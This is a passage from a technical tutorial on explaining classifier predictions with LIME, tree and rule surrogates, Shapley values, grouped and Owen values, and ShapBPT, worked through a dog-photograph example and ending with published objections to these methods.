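| Sampling | Draw the number of parts to keep, then the parts | Toss a coin for each part |
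| Distance D | Euclidean, between images | Cosine, between on/off patterns |
| Constant φ₀ | No | Yes |
| Limit on length | K parts in the fit | Every part in the fit, the top five on display |
| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge regression |

The difference in sampling affects how local the explanation is, because the kernel can give more weight to patterns close to the original only if the sample includes some. In the paper's version, every number of remaining parts is equally likely, so with 72 superpixels about 28% of the patterns have fewer than 20 missing. With coin tosses, a sample of 1,000 patterns will probably contain none like this.

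Ridge regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks them slightly but doesn't set any to zero. For text, the package limits the fit to K words, ten by default. It normally chooses them by fitting a ridge regression to all the words and keeping those with the largest weights, though it also offers the Lasso path as an option. People who report using LIME have therefore usually not run the algorithm printed in the paper.

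### The weights in the running example

In the dog example, all eight patterns are available, and if they count equally, the least-squares fit (with a constant) reduces to simple averages. Each region is present in four patterns and absent in the other four. Both groups contain every combination of the other two regions once, so the effects of those regions cancel in the difference between the averages:

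| Region | Average score when present | Average score when absent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face (A) | 0.6500 | 0.1375 | 0.5125 |
| Ears (B) | 0.5500 | 0.2375 | 0.3125 |
| Grass (C) | 0.4125 | 0.3750 | 0.0375 |

The average of all eight scores is 0.39375. Since each region is present half the time, the constant is 0.39375 minus half the sum of the weights, or −0.0375. For the complete photograph, the model gives

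g(1, 1, 1) = −0.0375 + 0.5125 + 0.3125 + 0.0375 = 0.825

but the classifier's score is 0.90. To see where the missing 0.075 comes from, write the eight scores as an exact formula, with a, b and c for the three entries of the simplified input:

f = 0.05 + 0.35a + 0.15b + 0.30ab + 0.05ac + 0.05bc − 0.05abc

The term 0.30ab is a bonus for showing the face and the ears together. A linear model cannot include the product ab, so it uses the closest linear approximation over these eight patterns, ½a + ½b − ¼. When both regions are present, this approximation equals 0.75, while ab equals 1. The model therefore includes only 0.225 of the 0.30 bonus, which leaves it 0.075 short. The three terms that involve the grass also cause small errors, but these cancel for the complete photograph.

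The substitute also splits the bonus evenly. The face's weight of 0.5125 consists of the 0.35 it adds on its own, 0.15 from the bonus, and 0.0125 from the terms with grass. The explanation doesn't show that 0.15 of this weight depends on the ears.

Suppose the explanation may show only two regions. In this balanced example, the Lasso reduces every weight by the same amount, stopping any weight that reaches zero. A reduction of 0.10 gives 0.4125, 0.2125 and 0, so the grass drops out, and the refit restores the other two weights to 0.5125 and 0.3125. At its default strength, the package's ridge penalty would shrink all three weights by a third if the sample contained only these eight patterns, but by about 0.4% with 1,000 equally weighted patterns.

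The linear model's score for the blank picture is −0.0375, which is impossible for a probability, because linear regression doesn't keep its output between 0 and 1. Real photographs can produce much larger errors of this kind. Shi, Zhang and Fan (2020), in *A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanation*, applied LIME to six photographs classified by the Inception network. For four of them, the linear model's output for the original photograph was above 1. For example, the network gave a butterfly a probability of 0.94, and the linear model gave it 1.67. R² ranged from 0.35 to 0.74, compared with 0.95 in the dog example. Fitting the log odds instead would keep the resulting probability between 0 and 1, but the weights would then describe changes in log odds, which fewer readers understand.

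### Decision trees

A regression tree can represent the bonus directly. Fitted to the same eight patterns, it splits on the face first, because that reduces the squared error most, and then splits both branches on the ears. Each leaf holds the average score of its patterns:

| Face | Ears | Score in the leaf |
|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.875 |
| present | absent | 0.425 |
| absent | present | 0.225 |
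| absent | absent | 0.050 |

The tree ignores the grass and has four numbers, the same number as the linear model, counting its constant. Its sum of squared errors is about a tenth of the linear model's (0.00375 against 0.03875), and its score for the complete photograph is only 0.025 too low. The tree also shows that the ears add 0.45 to the score when the face is visible and 0.175 when it isn't.

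Trees are a poor choice when the parts act independently. If ten words each add 0.05 to a score, a linear model can reproduce the score exactly with eleven numbers, while a tree has to split on all ten words along every branch, which produces 1,024 leaves.

Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, replaced LIME's linear model with a regression tree and called the result Tree-LIME. In their version of the objective, Ω is the depth of the tree. Their algorithm doesn't minimize the sum of the two costs, however. It starts with a depth of 1 and increases it until the tree's error on the explained image falls below a threshold or the depth reaches a maximum. For one photograph of a living room, the outputs were:

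| Class | Inception | Linear model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lamp | 0.479 | 0.626 | 0.431 |
| Studio couch | 0.420 | 0.681 | 0.468 |
| Pillow | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.019 |

The tree is closer in all three cases, and also on a handwritten 7 classified by a random forest, where its error is 0 against 0.053. This is weak evidence of local fidelity, because the algorithm adds depth until the error on the explained image is small, and the tables report that same error. A tree can bring this error to zero by putting the explained image in a leaf of its own, even if it gets every altered copy wrong. A fairer comparison would measure the errors on other patterns near the image. The tree was also faster to fit, but by at most a few hundredths of a second in a procedure that can take minutes.

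#### One tree for several classes

LIME explains each class separately. If a classifier gives "dog" and "wolf" similar probabilities, the user gets two lists of weights and has to combine them. *LIMEtree* (2020), which later appeared in a journal as *LIMETREE* (2025), points out that such explanations can present competing or contradictory evidence. It instead fits a single regression tree whose leaves hold a score for every class of interest.

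Suppose the leaf for "face and ears" holds 0.875 for "dog" and 0.05 for "wolf", and the leaf for "face without ears" holds 0.425 and 0.40. The user can see that hiding the ears changes the prediction from a confident "dog" to a near tie with "wolf". Separate trees for "dog" and "wolf" might split on different regions, so that no pair of leaves would describe the same altered photograph.

Linear explanations don't have to conflict either. If the classifier's scores add up to 1 and the fit for every class uses the same patterns and all the parts, then each part's weights add up to zero across the classes. For example, if the ears have a positive weight for one class, their weights for the other classes add up to an equally large negative number. This no longer holds under the limit K, because each class keeps its own K parts.

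*LIMEtree* measures complexity by the tree's depth or width, and gives conditions under which the tree fully reproduces the classifier. A tree with a leaf for every pattern can match every score if the mapping function always turns a given pattern into the same input. This condition fails when the software draws random values for absent features. With ten regions, complete agreement could take 1,024 leaves, too many for a person to read. The pilot user study had eight participants, too few to determine how large a tree readers can handle.

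### If-then rules

Anchors (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with a rule instead of a formula for the score. The rule is that as long as a few particular parts are present, the classifier will almost always predict the same class, whatever happens to the others. A rule's *precision* is the share of inputs that keep the original prediction, among the altered inputs that satisfy the rule. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it.

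In the running example, say that the classifier predicts "dog" when the score is at least 0.5. If all eight patterns are equally likely, the candidate rules compare as follows:

| If these are present | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Ears | 2 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| Face and ears | 2 of 2 | 2 of 8 |

Anchors sets a minimum precision, typically 95%, and searches for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that reach it. Here, that rule is "face and ears". With more parts, the algorithm can't try every rule. Instead, it starts from an empty rule and adds one part at a time, keeping the most promising candidates. It estimates their precision by querying the classifier on randomly altered inputs.

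The rule shows that the face and the ears are enough together but that neither is enough alone, which the linear weights don't show. It also makes clear where it applies. It doesn't cover the picture with the face and the grass but no ears, for which the linear model gives 0.5125, which would mean "dog", while the classifier's score is 0.45. However, a rule doesn't show whether the score is 0.51 or 0.99, or which parts count against the class. For a prediction close to the decision boundary, a precise rule may have to include nearly every part, and then it covers little beyond the original input.

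### Fidelity and length

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating the fidelity of an explanation on the sampled patterns and showing it to the user. They add that the same estimate could help to choose between linear models, trees and other families, but leave this to future work. For the dog photograph, the comparison looks like this:

| Explanation model | Numbers in the model | R² | Score for the complete photograph |
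|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, face only | 2 | 0.689 | 0.650 |
| Linear, face and ears | 3 | 0.945 | 0.806 |
| Linear, all three regions | 4 | 0.949 | 0.825 |
| Tree with four leaves | 4 | 0.995 | 0.875 |
| Tree with seven leaves | 7 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

The ears are clearly worth including, and the grass hardly improves the fit. If a longer linear model doesn't help but a tree of the same size does, the errors come from an interaction between the parts. A tree with seven leaves has higher fidelity but takes more effort to read, so whether it is worth using depends on what the reader needs, which can't be determined by a formula for Ω.

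Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether short explanations include the words a classifier used, rather than how well the explanation model fits. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 reviews of books and 1,600 of DVDs, limiting each classifier to at most ten words for any one review, and compared the explanations with those words. With ten words per explanation and 15,000 patterns, LIME recovered more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of classifier and both datasets. A method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left a tree's prediction unchanged.

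The test supports LIME's choice of parts but did not assess the accuracy of their weights. It also used classifiers for which a list of ten words could be a complete answer. A neural network may use every word of a review, in which case no ten-word list would be complete.

### Testing on patterns outside the fit

R² computed on the patterns used for fitting overestimates how well the regression fits other patterns, because the regression also fits random peculiarities of its sample. The overestimate is largest when there are barely more patterns than coefficients.

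The standard remedy for overfitting in machine learning is to hold out some data and measure the error on it. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), recommend doing this with altered inputs, using one set to fit the weights, another to help choose settings such as K or the depth of a tree, and a third for the final estimate of the error. To their knowledge, existing implementations of LIME don't do this and can therefore overfit when the number of patterns is small. Holding out 200 of 1,000 patterns requires no additional queries, but it leaves fewer scores for the fit.

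A held-out test still only covers patterns of the kind the software sampled, so its results can mislead. In 2020, Shi, Zhang and Fan proposed an improvement to LIME that raised R² on the six photographs to between 0.89 and 0.99, but it also changed the sample. By their description, each pattern switches on a single superpixel, or two or three that all touch one another. The higher R² therefore measures success at a different task, on pictures in which nearly everything is missing. A fair comparison of two explanation models requires testing both on the same patterns.

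### Explanations as local approximations

The choice of patterns is also central to Han and colleagues' theory. They show that eight well-known methods solve the same problem, which is to find the simple model with the smallest average error over a neighbourhood of the explained input:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is random noise that turns x into a nearby input, and ℓ is the loss for that input. This ξ is different from the ξ(x) in LIME's objective. All eight methods use linear models and differ only in their neighbourhoods and losses. Some compare the outputs of f and g by squared error. Others compare the *gradients* of f and g, which measure how fast the output changes with each number in the input.

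| Method | Neighbourhood of x | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Parts switched off, weighted by an exponential kernel | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | Parts switched off, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One part at a time | Squared error |
| C-LIME | x plus bell-shaped random noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus bell-shaped random noise | Gradients |
| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
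| Integrated Gradients | x multiplied by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | x multiplied by a factor very close to 1 | Gradients |

Two of these methods can therefore give different results for the same prediction without either being wrong. Suppose a classifier adds 0.002 to its score for every unit of some input, and that input is 50 in the example being explained. SmoothGrad gives 0.002, the effect of one more unit. LIME, with zero as the replacement value, gives 0.10, the effect of all 50 units.

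Han and colleagues object that LIME doesn't strictly approximate the classifier, because g takes zeros and ones as input while f takes, for example, pixel values. One can answer that g approximates the combination f(h_x(z')), which does take zeros and ones, but this combination can hide much of what the classifier does. They give the example of a classifier built from sine functions. If the explained value is π and the replacement value is 0, the sine is zero at both, so a method that only switches the input on and off gives that input no weight, even though the score rises to 1 and falls again between the two values.

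#### No best method for every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the family G can achieve over all inputs. No matter how accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. They prove this by finding an input where the explanation's error is at least d and building a neighbourhood around it.

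For linear models of the dog example's eight patterns, d is 0.075 in absolute error. Every choice of three weights and a constant is wrong by at least that much for some pattern. Much larger errors are possible if the fit concentrates on one corner of the table:

| Patterns used in the fit | Face | Ears | Grass | Constant | Error, complete photograph | Error, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
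| The photograph and the three copies with one region hidden | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.30 |
| All eight | 0.5125 | 0.3125 | 0.0375 | −0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.0875 |
| The blank picture and the three copies with one region shown | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |

The face's weight ranges from 0.35 to 0.65 across the rows, and the weights in each row minimize the squared error on that row's patterns. The first row suits someone who wants to know what would happen if a single region were removed, and the last row suits someone who wants to know the effect of each region alone.

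The theorem is less restrictive than its name suggests, because it guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may consist of inputs nobody cares about. It also doesn't apply when d is zero, because the classifier then belongs to the family G and one explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this special case as a criterion for choosing a method. If the classifier belongs to G, the method should recover it exactly. This check can reveal errors in a method, but it can't show how well the method works on a classifier that is far from linear.

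The user therefore has to choose the neighbourhood before comparing explanation models, and the software should keep that choice separate from the others. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues proposed such a design in 2019 under the name bLIMEy, short for "build LIME yourself". It treats the simplified representation, the sampling and the explanation model as separate modules. A user can, for instance, keep the superpixels and the sampled patterns, replace the linear model with a tree, and attribute any change in fidelity to the tree.

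## Shapley values over groups of inputs

LIME fits its weights with a loss, a kernel and a penalty that its designers chose by rule of thumb, and different choices give different weights. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee kept the linear explanation model but started with three properties that its weights should have, then looked for the weights that satisfy them.

### Three properties

In the table, f_x(z') is short for f(h_x(z')), the classifier's score for the pattern z', and z'∖i is z' with part i switched off.

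| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | The explanation model gives the explained input exactly the classifier's score | f(x) = g(x') = φ₀ + Σ φᵢx'ᵢ |
| Missingness | A part that the explained input lacks gets no weight | x'ᵢ = 0 ⟹ φᵢ = 0 |
| Consistency | If part i adds at least as much to the score of f' as to the score of f in every pattern, its weight for f' is at least as large | f'_x(z') − f'_x(z'∖i) ≥ f_x(z') − f_x(z'∖i) for all z' ⟹ φᵢ(f', x) ≥ φᵢ(f, x) |

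The equal-weight regression for the dog photograph fails local accuracy because it gives the complete picture 0.825 instead of 0.90. It satisfies consistency, since each weight is a plain average of the increases its region causes. Missingness makes no difference for the photograph because x' is all ones. Missingness matters if, for example, a text explanation has an entry for every word in a large vocabulary, most of which the message doesn't contain.

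Lundberg and Lee's theorem is that only one set of weights has all three properties:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f_x(S ∪ {i}) − f_x(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes i, and the second bracket is the increase in the score when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. The results are the Shapley values, and φ₀ is the score of the input with every part switched off. (The formula printed in the 2017 paper puts the size of the larger set into the factorials, where the size of the smaller one belongs.)

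Taken literally, the three properties also allow rules other than the Shapley values. Suppose a program always reveals the face first, then the ears, then the grass, and credits each region with the increase at its turn. The weights, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.05, add up to the right total, and they are consistent because a larger increase at a region's turn means a larger weight. The theorem rests on a 1985 result by Peyton Young that also requires symmetry, meaning that two parts with the same effect in every pattern must get the same weight. Lundberg and Lee call symmetry redundant in their setting, but the fixed-order example shows that it is needed. When symmetry is added to the three properties, the Shapley values are the only weights that satisfy them all.

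The theorem also holds only for a given mapping function h_x, as Lundberg and Lee state. It therefore does not help in choosing the parts or the replacement values. In the medical example, the exact definition and the assumption of independence divided the credit differently, but both results are Shapley values and have all three properties.

### The running example

Three regions can appear in six orders. Each row below starts from the blank picture and shows how much each region adds when it appears.

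| Order of appearance | Face (A) | Ears (B) | Grass (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| face, ears, grass | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| face, grass, ears | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| ears, face, grass | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| ears, grass, face | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| grass, face, ears | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| grass, ears, face | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.508** | **0.308** | **0.033** |

Every row adds up to 0.85, the rise from 0.05 for the blank picture to 0.90 for the complete one, so the averages also add up to 0.85 before rounding.

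These weights are close to the equal-weight regression's 0.5125, 0.3125 and 0.0375 because both methods average the same increases. The face adds 0.35 on a blank picture, 0.65 beside the ears, 0.40 beside the grass and 0.65 beside both. The regression gives each increase a quarter of the total weight, while the Shapley value gives a third each to the first and last and a sixth each to the other two.

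### The Shapley kernel

A regression can also produce Shapley values, with the right settings in LIME's objective. Lundberg and Lee's second theorem sets the penalty to zero, keeps the squared error and replaces the locality kernel with the *Shapley kernel*:

π(z') = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z'|) × |z'| × (M − |z'|) ]

Here |z'| is the number of parts present and C(M, |z'|) is the number of patterns with that many parts. For the empty and the full pattern the denominator is zero and the weight infinite, which forces the model to match both scores exactly. With three parts, a pattern with one part present has the weight 2/(3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3, and a pattern with two has 2/(3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3. All six partial patterns therefore count equally, and the fit takes five steps:

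1. Match the blank picture: φ₀ = 0.05.
2. Match the complete picture: the three weights must add up to 0.85.
3. Fit the face. The picture with only the face has the score 0.40, which fits a weight of 0.35. The picture with everything except the face has the score 0.25, which fits a weight of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.50.
4. Do the same for the others. The ears get 0.30, midway between 0.15 and 0.45, and the grass gets 0.025, midway between 0 and 0.05.
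5. Correct the total. The midpoints add up to 0.825, which is 0.025 too little. Least squares spreads the shortfall evenly, adding 0.0083 to each weight, and the results are 0.508, 0.308 and 0.033.

With more parts, the kernel's weights vary widely. For ten parts, a pattern with only one part present or only one missing has weight 0.1, while a pattern with five present has weight 0.0014, one seventieth as much. The kernel thus gives a nearly blank picture the same weight as a nearly complete one, so SHAP is not local in the sense of LIME's kernel.

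When there are too many patterns to score, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of them. It uses each score to estimate every weight, whereas the older sampling method estimates one part's value at a time. Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on a decision tree that used all 10 of its inputs and another that used 3 of 100, and found that Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries for similar accuracy.

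They also tested whether people divide credit as Shapley values do. In one story, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, but 2 for a patient with both. Each symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of 1. In the other story, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and together won $5 because the best score was five. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The answers of 30 participants for the first story and 52 for the second agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. However, participants were asked to divide the result among the inputs, so the study assumed that people want an explanation to divide it.

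### What happens when parts are merged

Suppose another classifier returns 0.9 when the face, the ears and the grass are all visible and 0 otherwise. In any order, the last region to appear adds the entire 0.9. Each region comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets 0.30. If the segmentation merges the ears and the grass, while the classifier and the photograph stay the same, only two orders remain. The face comes last in one of them, so its value rises to 0.45. The merged region also gets 0.45, although the ears and the grass had a total of 0.60 as separate regions.

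The cause is an *interaction*, a change in the score that occurs only when several parts are present together. The Shapley value divides an interaction equally among the parts involved. After a merger, it divides the same interaction equally among the groups involved, however many members each contributes. For an interaction of size 1, one group's share changes as follows:

| Parts involved in the interaction | Sum of the members' shares | Share of the group | Difference |
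|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both in the group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two, one of them in the group | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three, two in the group and one outside | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| Three, each in a different group | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Four, two in each of two groups | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The third row accounts for the example, since a sixth of 0.9 is 0.15. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) derives the general result for Shapley values that measure a model's accuracy, and the same algebra applies to scores. Interactions inside a group cancel, as do those between two parts in different groups. Only interactions among three or more parts that reach across groups can leave a difference. The last two rows show that even these leave none if every group involved contributes the same number of parts.

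In the dog example, merging the face and the ears raises their total Shapley value only slightly, from 0.817 to 0.825. The bonus of 0.30 for the face with the ears involves only those two parts, so merging them doesn't affect it. The difference comes entirely from the three-way term of −0.05.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) gives two conditions that together guarantee that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and features in different groups must be independent. Independence is necessary for the guarantee because the method replaces missing features by conditional expectations. If two features carry the same information, whichever is added second contributes little, which creates interactions in the scores even when the model has none.

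Jullum and colleagues' simulations with ten features confirm the effect of correlation. For linear models, the two calculations differed more as the correlation between groups grew, and adding products of two features from different groups did not change this. For a non-linear model with terms such as ab² + a²b, where a and b are in different groups, the two calculations disagreed strongly even when the features were independent. Each of these terms involves only two features, so the exact values must agree. The disagreement probably comes from sampling error, because they estimated every expectation from 1,000 random draws.

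Jullum and colleagues recommend computing the values for groups directly, mainly because this takes much less computation. With 50 features in five groups, the number of terms in the formula falls by a factor of more than 10¹³. In one application, they explained a random forest that predicted car insurance claims from 23 features. They used three groups, which need only eight patterns: personal information, track record and car. For a father of two with a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the track record raised the predicted probability of a claim considerably. They know of no gold standard for forming groups and suggest comparing several groupings of the same features.

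### Hierarchies of parts

A value for a whole group doesn't show which of its members mattered. *Owen values*, introduced by Guillermo Owen in 1977, give each part its own weight but use only some combinations of parts. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, AAAI 2026) illustrates the rule with six parts in three teams: {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Part 1 may appear with or without its teammate, part 2, but the parts of the second team must be all present or all absent. The value of part 1 is therefore an average of 8 increases, instead of the 32 in the ordinary Shapley value.

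The teammates' Owen values add up to the Shapley value of the team. A hierarchy thus passes the effect of merging on to the individual parts:

| Parts teamed up | Dog example: face, ears, grass | All-or-nothing classifier: face, ears, grass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5083, 0.3083, 0.0333 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 |
| Ears and grass | 0.5000, 0.3125, 0.0375 | 0.45, 0.225, 0.225 |
| Face and ears | 0.5125, 0.3125, 0.0250 | 0.225, 0.225, 0.45 |

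For images, SHAP's Partition Explainer uses a hierarchy of rectangles. It cuts the picture in half across its longer side, cuts each half in the same way, and can continue down to single pixels. Rashid and colleagues derive a compact formula for hierarchies in which every region T splits into two:

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ Ωᵢ(Q, T₁)

T₁ is the half that contains pixel i, T₂ is the other half, and Q is everything visible outside T. The formula averages the pixel's value when T₂ is visible and its value when T₂ is hidden. When a region can't be split further, or the program stops splitting it, each of its pixels gets an equal share of the region's increase.

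Each split takes two queries for a given Q and leaves four smaller problems, because the program has to examine each half with and without the other. Splitting the whole picture through d levels takes ⅔(4^d − 1) queries, not counting those for the blank and complete pictures. (The paper has d − 1 in the exponent, which would mean the first split took no queries.) Four levels give 16 regions and take 170 queries, whereas exact Shapley values for the same regions take 65,536. Eight levels give 256 regions but take 43,690 queries. The software therefore sets a fixed limit on queries, splitting the regions with the largest values first and leaving the rest whole.

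#### Partitions that follow the image

Rectangles waste part of this budget. If a bird sits across the middle of the picture, the first cut runs through it, and the program needs many more cuts to trace its outline. Rashid and colleagues replace the rectangles with a *binary partition tree*, an older technique from image processing. It starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance:

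distance = (colour range)² × area × √perimeter

All three quantities are measured on the merged region, and the first term is the sum of the squared ranges of the three colour channels. Regions of similar colour merge early, and the area term keeps the tree balanced. Once all regions have merged into one, the method works back down the tree, splitting the regions with the largest values. Unlike LIME's superpixels, the regions can therefore be refined based on the classifier's scores.

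In a test on 100 images with 100 queries each, removing the colour term reduced the best overlap with the object's true outline by 24%, while removing the perimeter term reduced it by 4%.

The main comparison used budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 queries and covered several tasks, including classifying photographs with a ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, detecting objects and finding defects in hazelnuts. Averaged over the experiments, ShapBPT beat SHAP's rectangles on insertion, deletion and two measures of overlap with object outlines. On 574 photographs with the ResNet-50, however, the rectangles had a slightly better insertion score and a worse deletion score. Measures of overlap favour any method that follows outlines, whether or not the classifier uses the whole object.

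To avoid this problem, one experiment replaced the classifier with a formula whose score is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. The object's outline is then the correct answer by construction, and ShapBPT beat the rectangles at every budget. But the formula has no interactions, so every hierarchy that goes down to single pixels would give the same values. The experiment therefore shows that ShapBPT finds the object with fewer queries, but not which hierarchy divides interactions more sensibly.

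The comparison with LIME is less convincing because Rashid and colleagues gave LIME one region for every five queries, or 200 regions for a budget of 1,000, which leaves only five scores for each weight.

Twenty people also ranked four explanations for each of four photographs. ShapBPT came first in 51% of the rankings, Grad-CAM (a method that uses a network's internal activity) in 33%, LIME in 10% and SHAP's rectangles in 6%. Like the ratings in Knab and colleagues' survey, these rankings measure only how convincing the explanations look.

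### Objections and replies

A central complaint of Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, is that Shapley values depend on the list of parts. They consider a feature that a dataset contains twice, and the same thing can happen in a picture. With the grass left out, the face gets 0.50 and the ears get 0.30. If the ears are then split into left and right, and either ear affects the classifier as much as both, the face rises to 0.55 and the ears get 0.125 each, or 0.25 together. In a table, a harmless-looking feature could duplicate a sensitive one by correlating with it perfectly, and two audits of the same model could then reach different figures.

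Grouping is one way to address duplicated features, since merging them restores the original values, but someone has to notice the duplication. Kumar and colleagues discuss another, *asymmetric Shapley values*, which average only over orders that place causes before their effects. If one feature is merely a consequence of the other, it then gets a value of zero. This approach gives up symmetry and requires causal knowledge, which Kumar and colleagues consider a serious limitation. It is hard to say what the causal order of superpixels would be.

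Kumar and colleagues also question the additivity axiom in Shapley's original theorem, which requires the values for the sum of two games to equal the sums of the values for each game. Game theorists have called the axiom mathematically convenient, and it has no obvious meaning for explanations. SHAP doesn't depend on it, because Young's theorem uses consistency instead. But the weights are the same, so SHAP still has the consequence that Kumar and colleagues criticize. If a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the result. With the values 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though one value is a hundred times the other. The equal split is reasonable if the question is only whether each value is known, because the expected product is zero if either is unknown. It is a poor guide to how the output varies with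 the size of each value.

Three papers from 2023 compare Shapley values with logical rules. They call a feature *relevant* if it belongs to at least one irreducible rule, a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any of them were dropped. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero, and an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misleading rankings occur for yes/no functions with any number of variables.

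A feature can get a nonzero Shapley value even when it is irrelevant to the prediction. For example, a classifier might read two yes/no features, a and b, and return 1 unless a = 0 and b = 1. The explained input has a = 1 and b = 1. Because a = 1 guarantees an output of 1, b is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Learning b first lowers it to 0.50, while learning b after a changes nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of −0.125 for b and 0.375 for a.

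The reply is that the two approaches serve different purposes. When a is unknown, b = 1 makes an output of 1 less likely, and the Shapley value reflects this. Someone who wants to know which values are enough for the prediction needs a rule, such as those that Anchors finds. The objection still applies to anyone who reads a SHAP ranking as a list of sufficient reasons. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that Shapley values mislead because they count sets of features that an explanation should exclude. Owen values also exclude sets, but based on a hierarchy rather than logical relevance.

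Another objection is that classifiers can be built to exploit the unrealistic inputs Kernel SHAP generates. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020), who built classifiers that discriminate on real data but behave differently on these inputs, so the explanations made them look fair. Replacement values that respect correlations between features would make the attack harder, because the altered inputs would look more like real ones. But conditional expectations would again be hard to estimate, and unused features would again receive credit.

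Finally, Shapley values don't show how to change a result. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0, and a person with x = 1 gets 2, so the Shapley value of x is 2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, though the large positive value might suggest raising x. One can defend the value as the answer to a contrastive question, namely why the score is 2 and not the average of 0. For the dog photograph, the question is why the score is 0.90 and not the 0.05 of a blank picture. *Counterfactual explanations* are better suited to a person who wants a different outcome, because they search directly for changes that would produce it.

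## What the coefficients say about the classifier

LIME's weights come from pictures in which about half the regions are missing. They may therefore not describe how the classifier behaves near the explained input, as the local explanation in LIME's name should.

### The weights after many samples

Because LIME draws its patterns at random, its weights differ from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that for images this variation disappears as the sample grows. The weights approach fixed numbers that depend only on the classifier, the photograph and LIME's settings. The exact formula is complicated because of the locality kernel, but for a very wide kernel it reduces to

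βⱼ = 2 × (E[f | region j is on] − E[f])

where E is the average over random patterns. Each region is on in half the patterns, so this equals the average score with the region minus the average score without it, the same difference that gave the face a weight of 0.5125 in the dog example. The weight therefore describes the effect of the face when a random half of the other regions are missing. In the complete photograph, hiding the face lowers the score by 0.65.

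The locality kernel should reduce this difference by giving more weight to nearly complete pictures. In the software's default settings for images, however, it has little effect. If t is the share of regions that are missing, a pattern counts in the fit with the weight

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2 × 0.25²))

A pattern with half its regions missing has half the weight of the complete photograph. With 72 regions, about 70% of the random patterns have between 32 and 40 missing, and their weights range only from 0.60 to 0.41. Weighting by the kernel lowers the average share of missing regions from 50% to about 49%, so the formula for a very wide kernel describes LIME's default behaviour well.

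The proof gives little guidance on how many patterns to draw. The number it requires grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and rises steeply as the kernel narrows. For 72 regions and the default kernel, it exceeds 10⁴⁰, even without the constants. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor in such cases. In their tests on handwritten digits, 1,000 patterns were enough for the weights to match the theory closely.

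### Two simple classifiers

Garreau and Mardaoui also work out the weights for classifiers whose behaviour is fully known. One is a *shape detector*, which returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the photograph contains the shape and the replacement value is black. If the whole shape lies in one region, that region gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0, which is clearly right.

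If the shape extends over p regions, each of them gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel. Showing one region makes a difference only if the other p − 1 are also visible, and this happens in that share of the patterns. The three superpixels that each held a piece of an identification code were an example of this. The Shapley value would instead be 1/p:

| Regions that contain part of the shape | LIME weight of each | Sum of the LIME weights | Shapley value of each |
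|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.2 |
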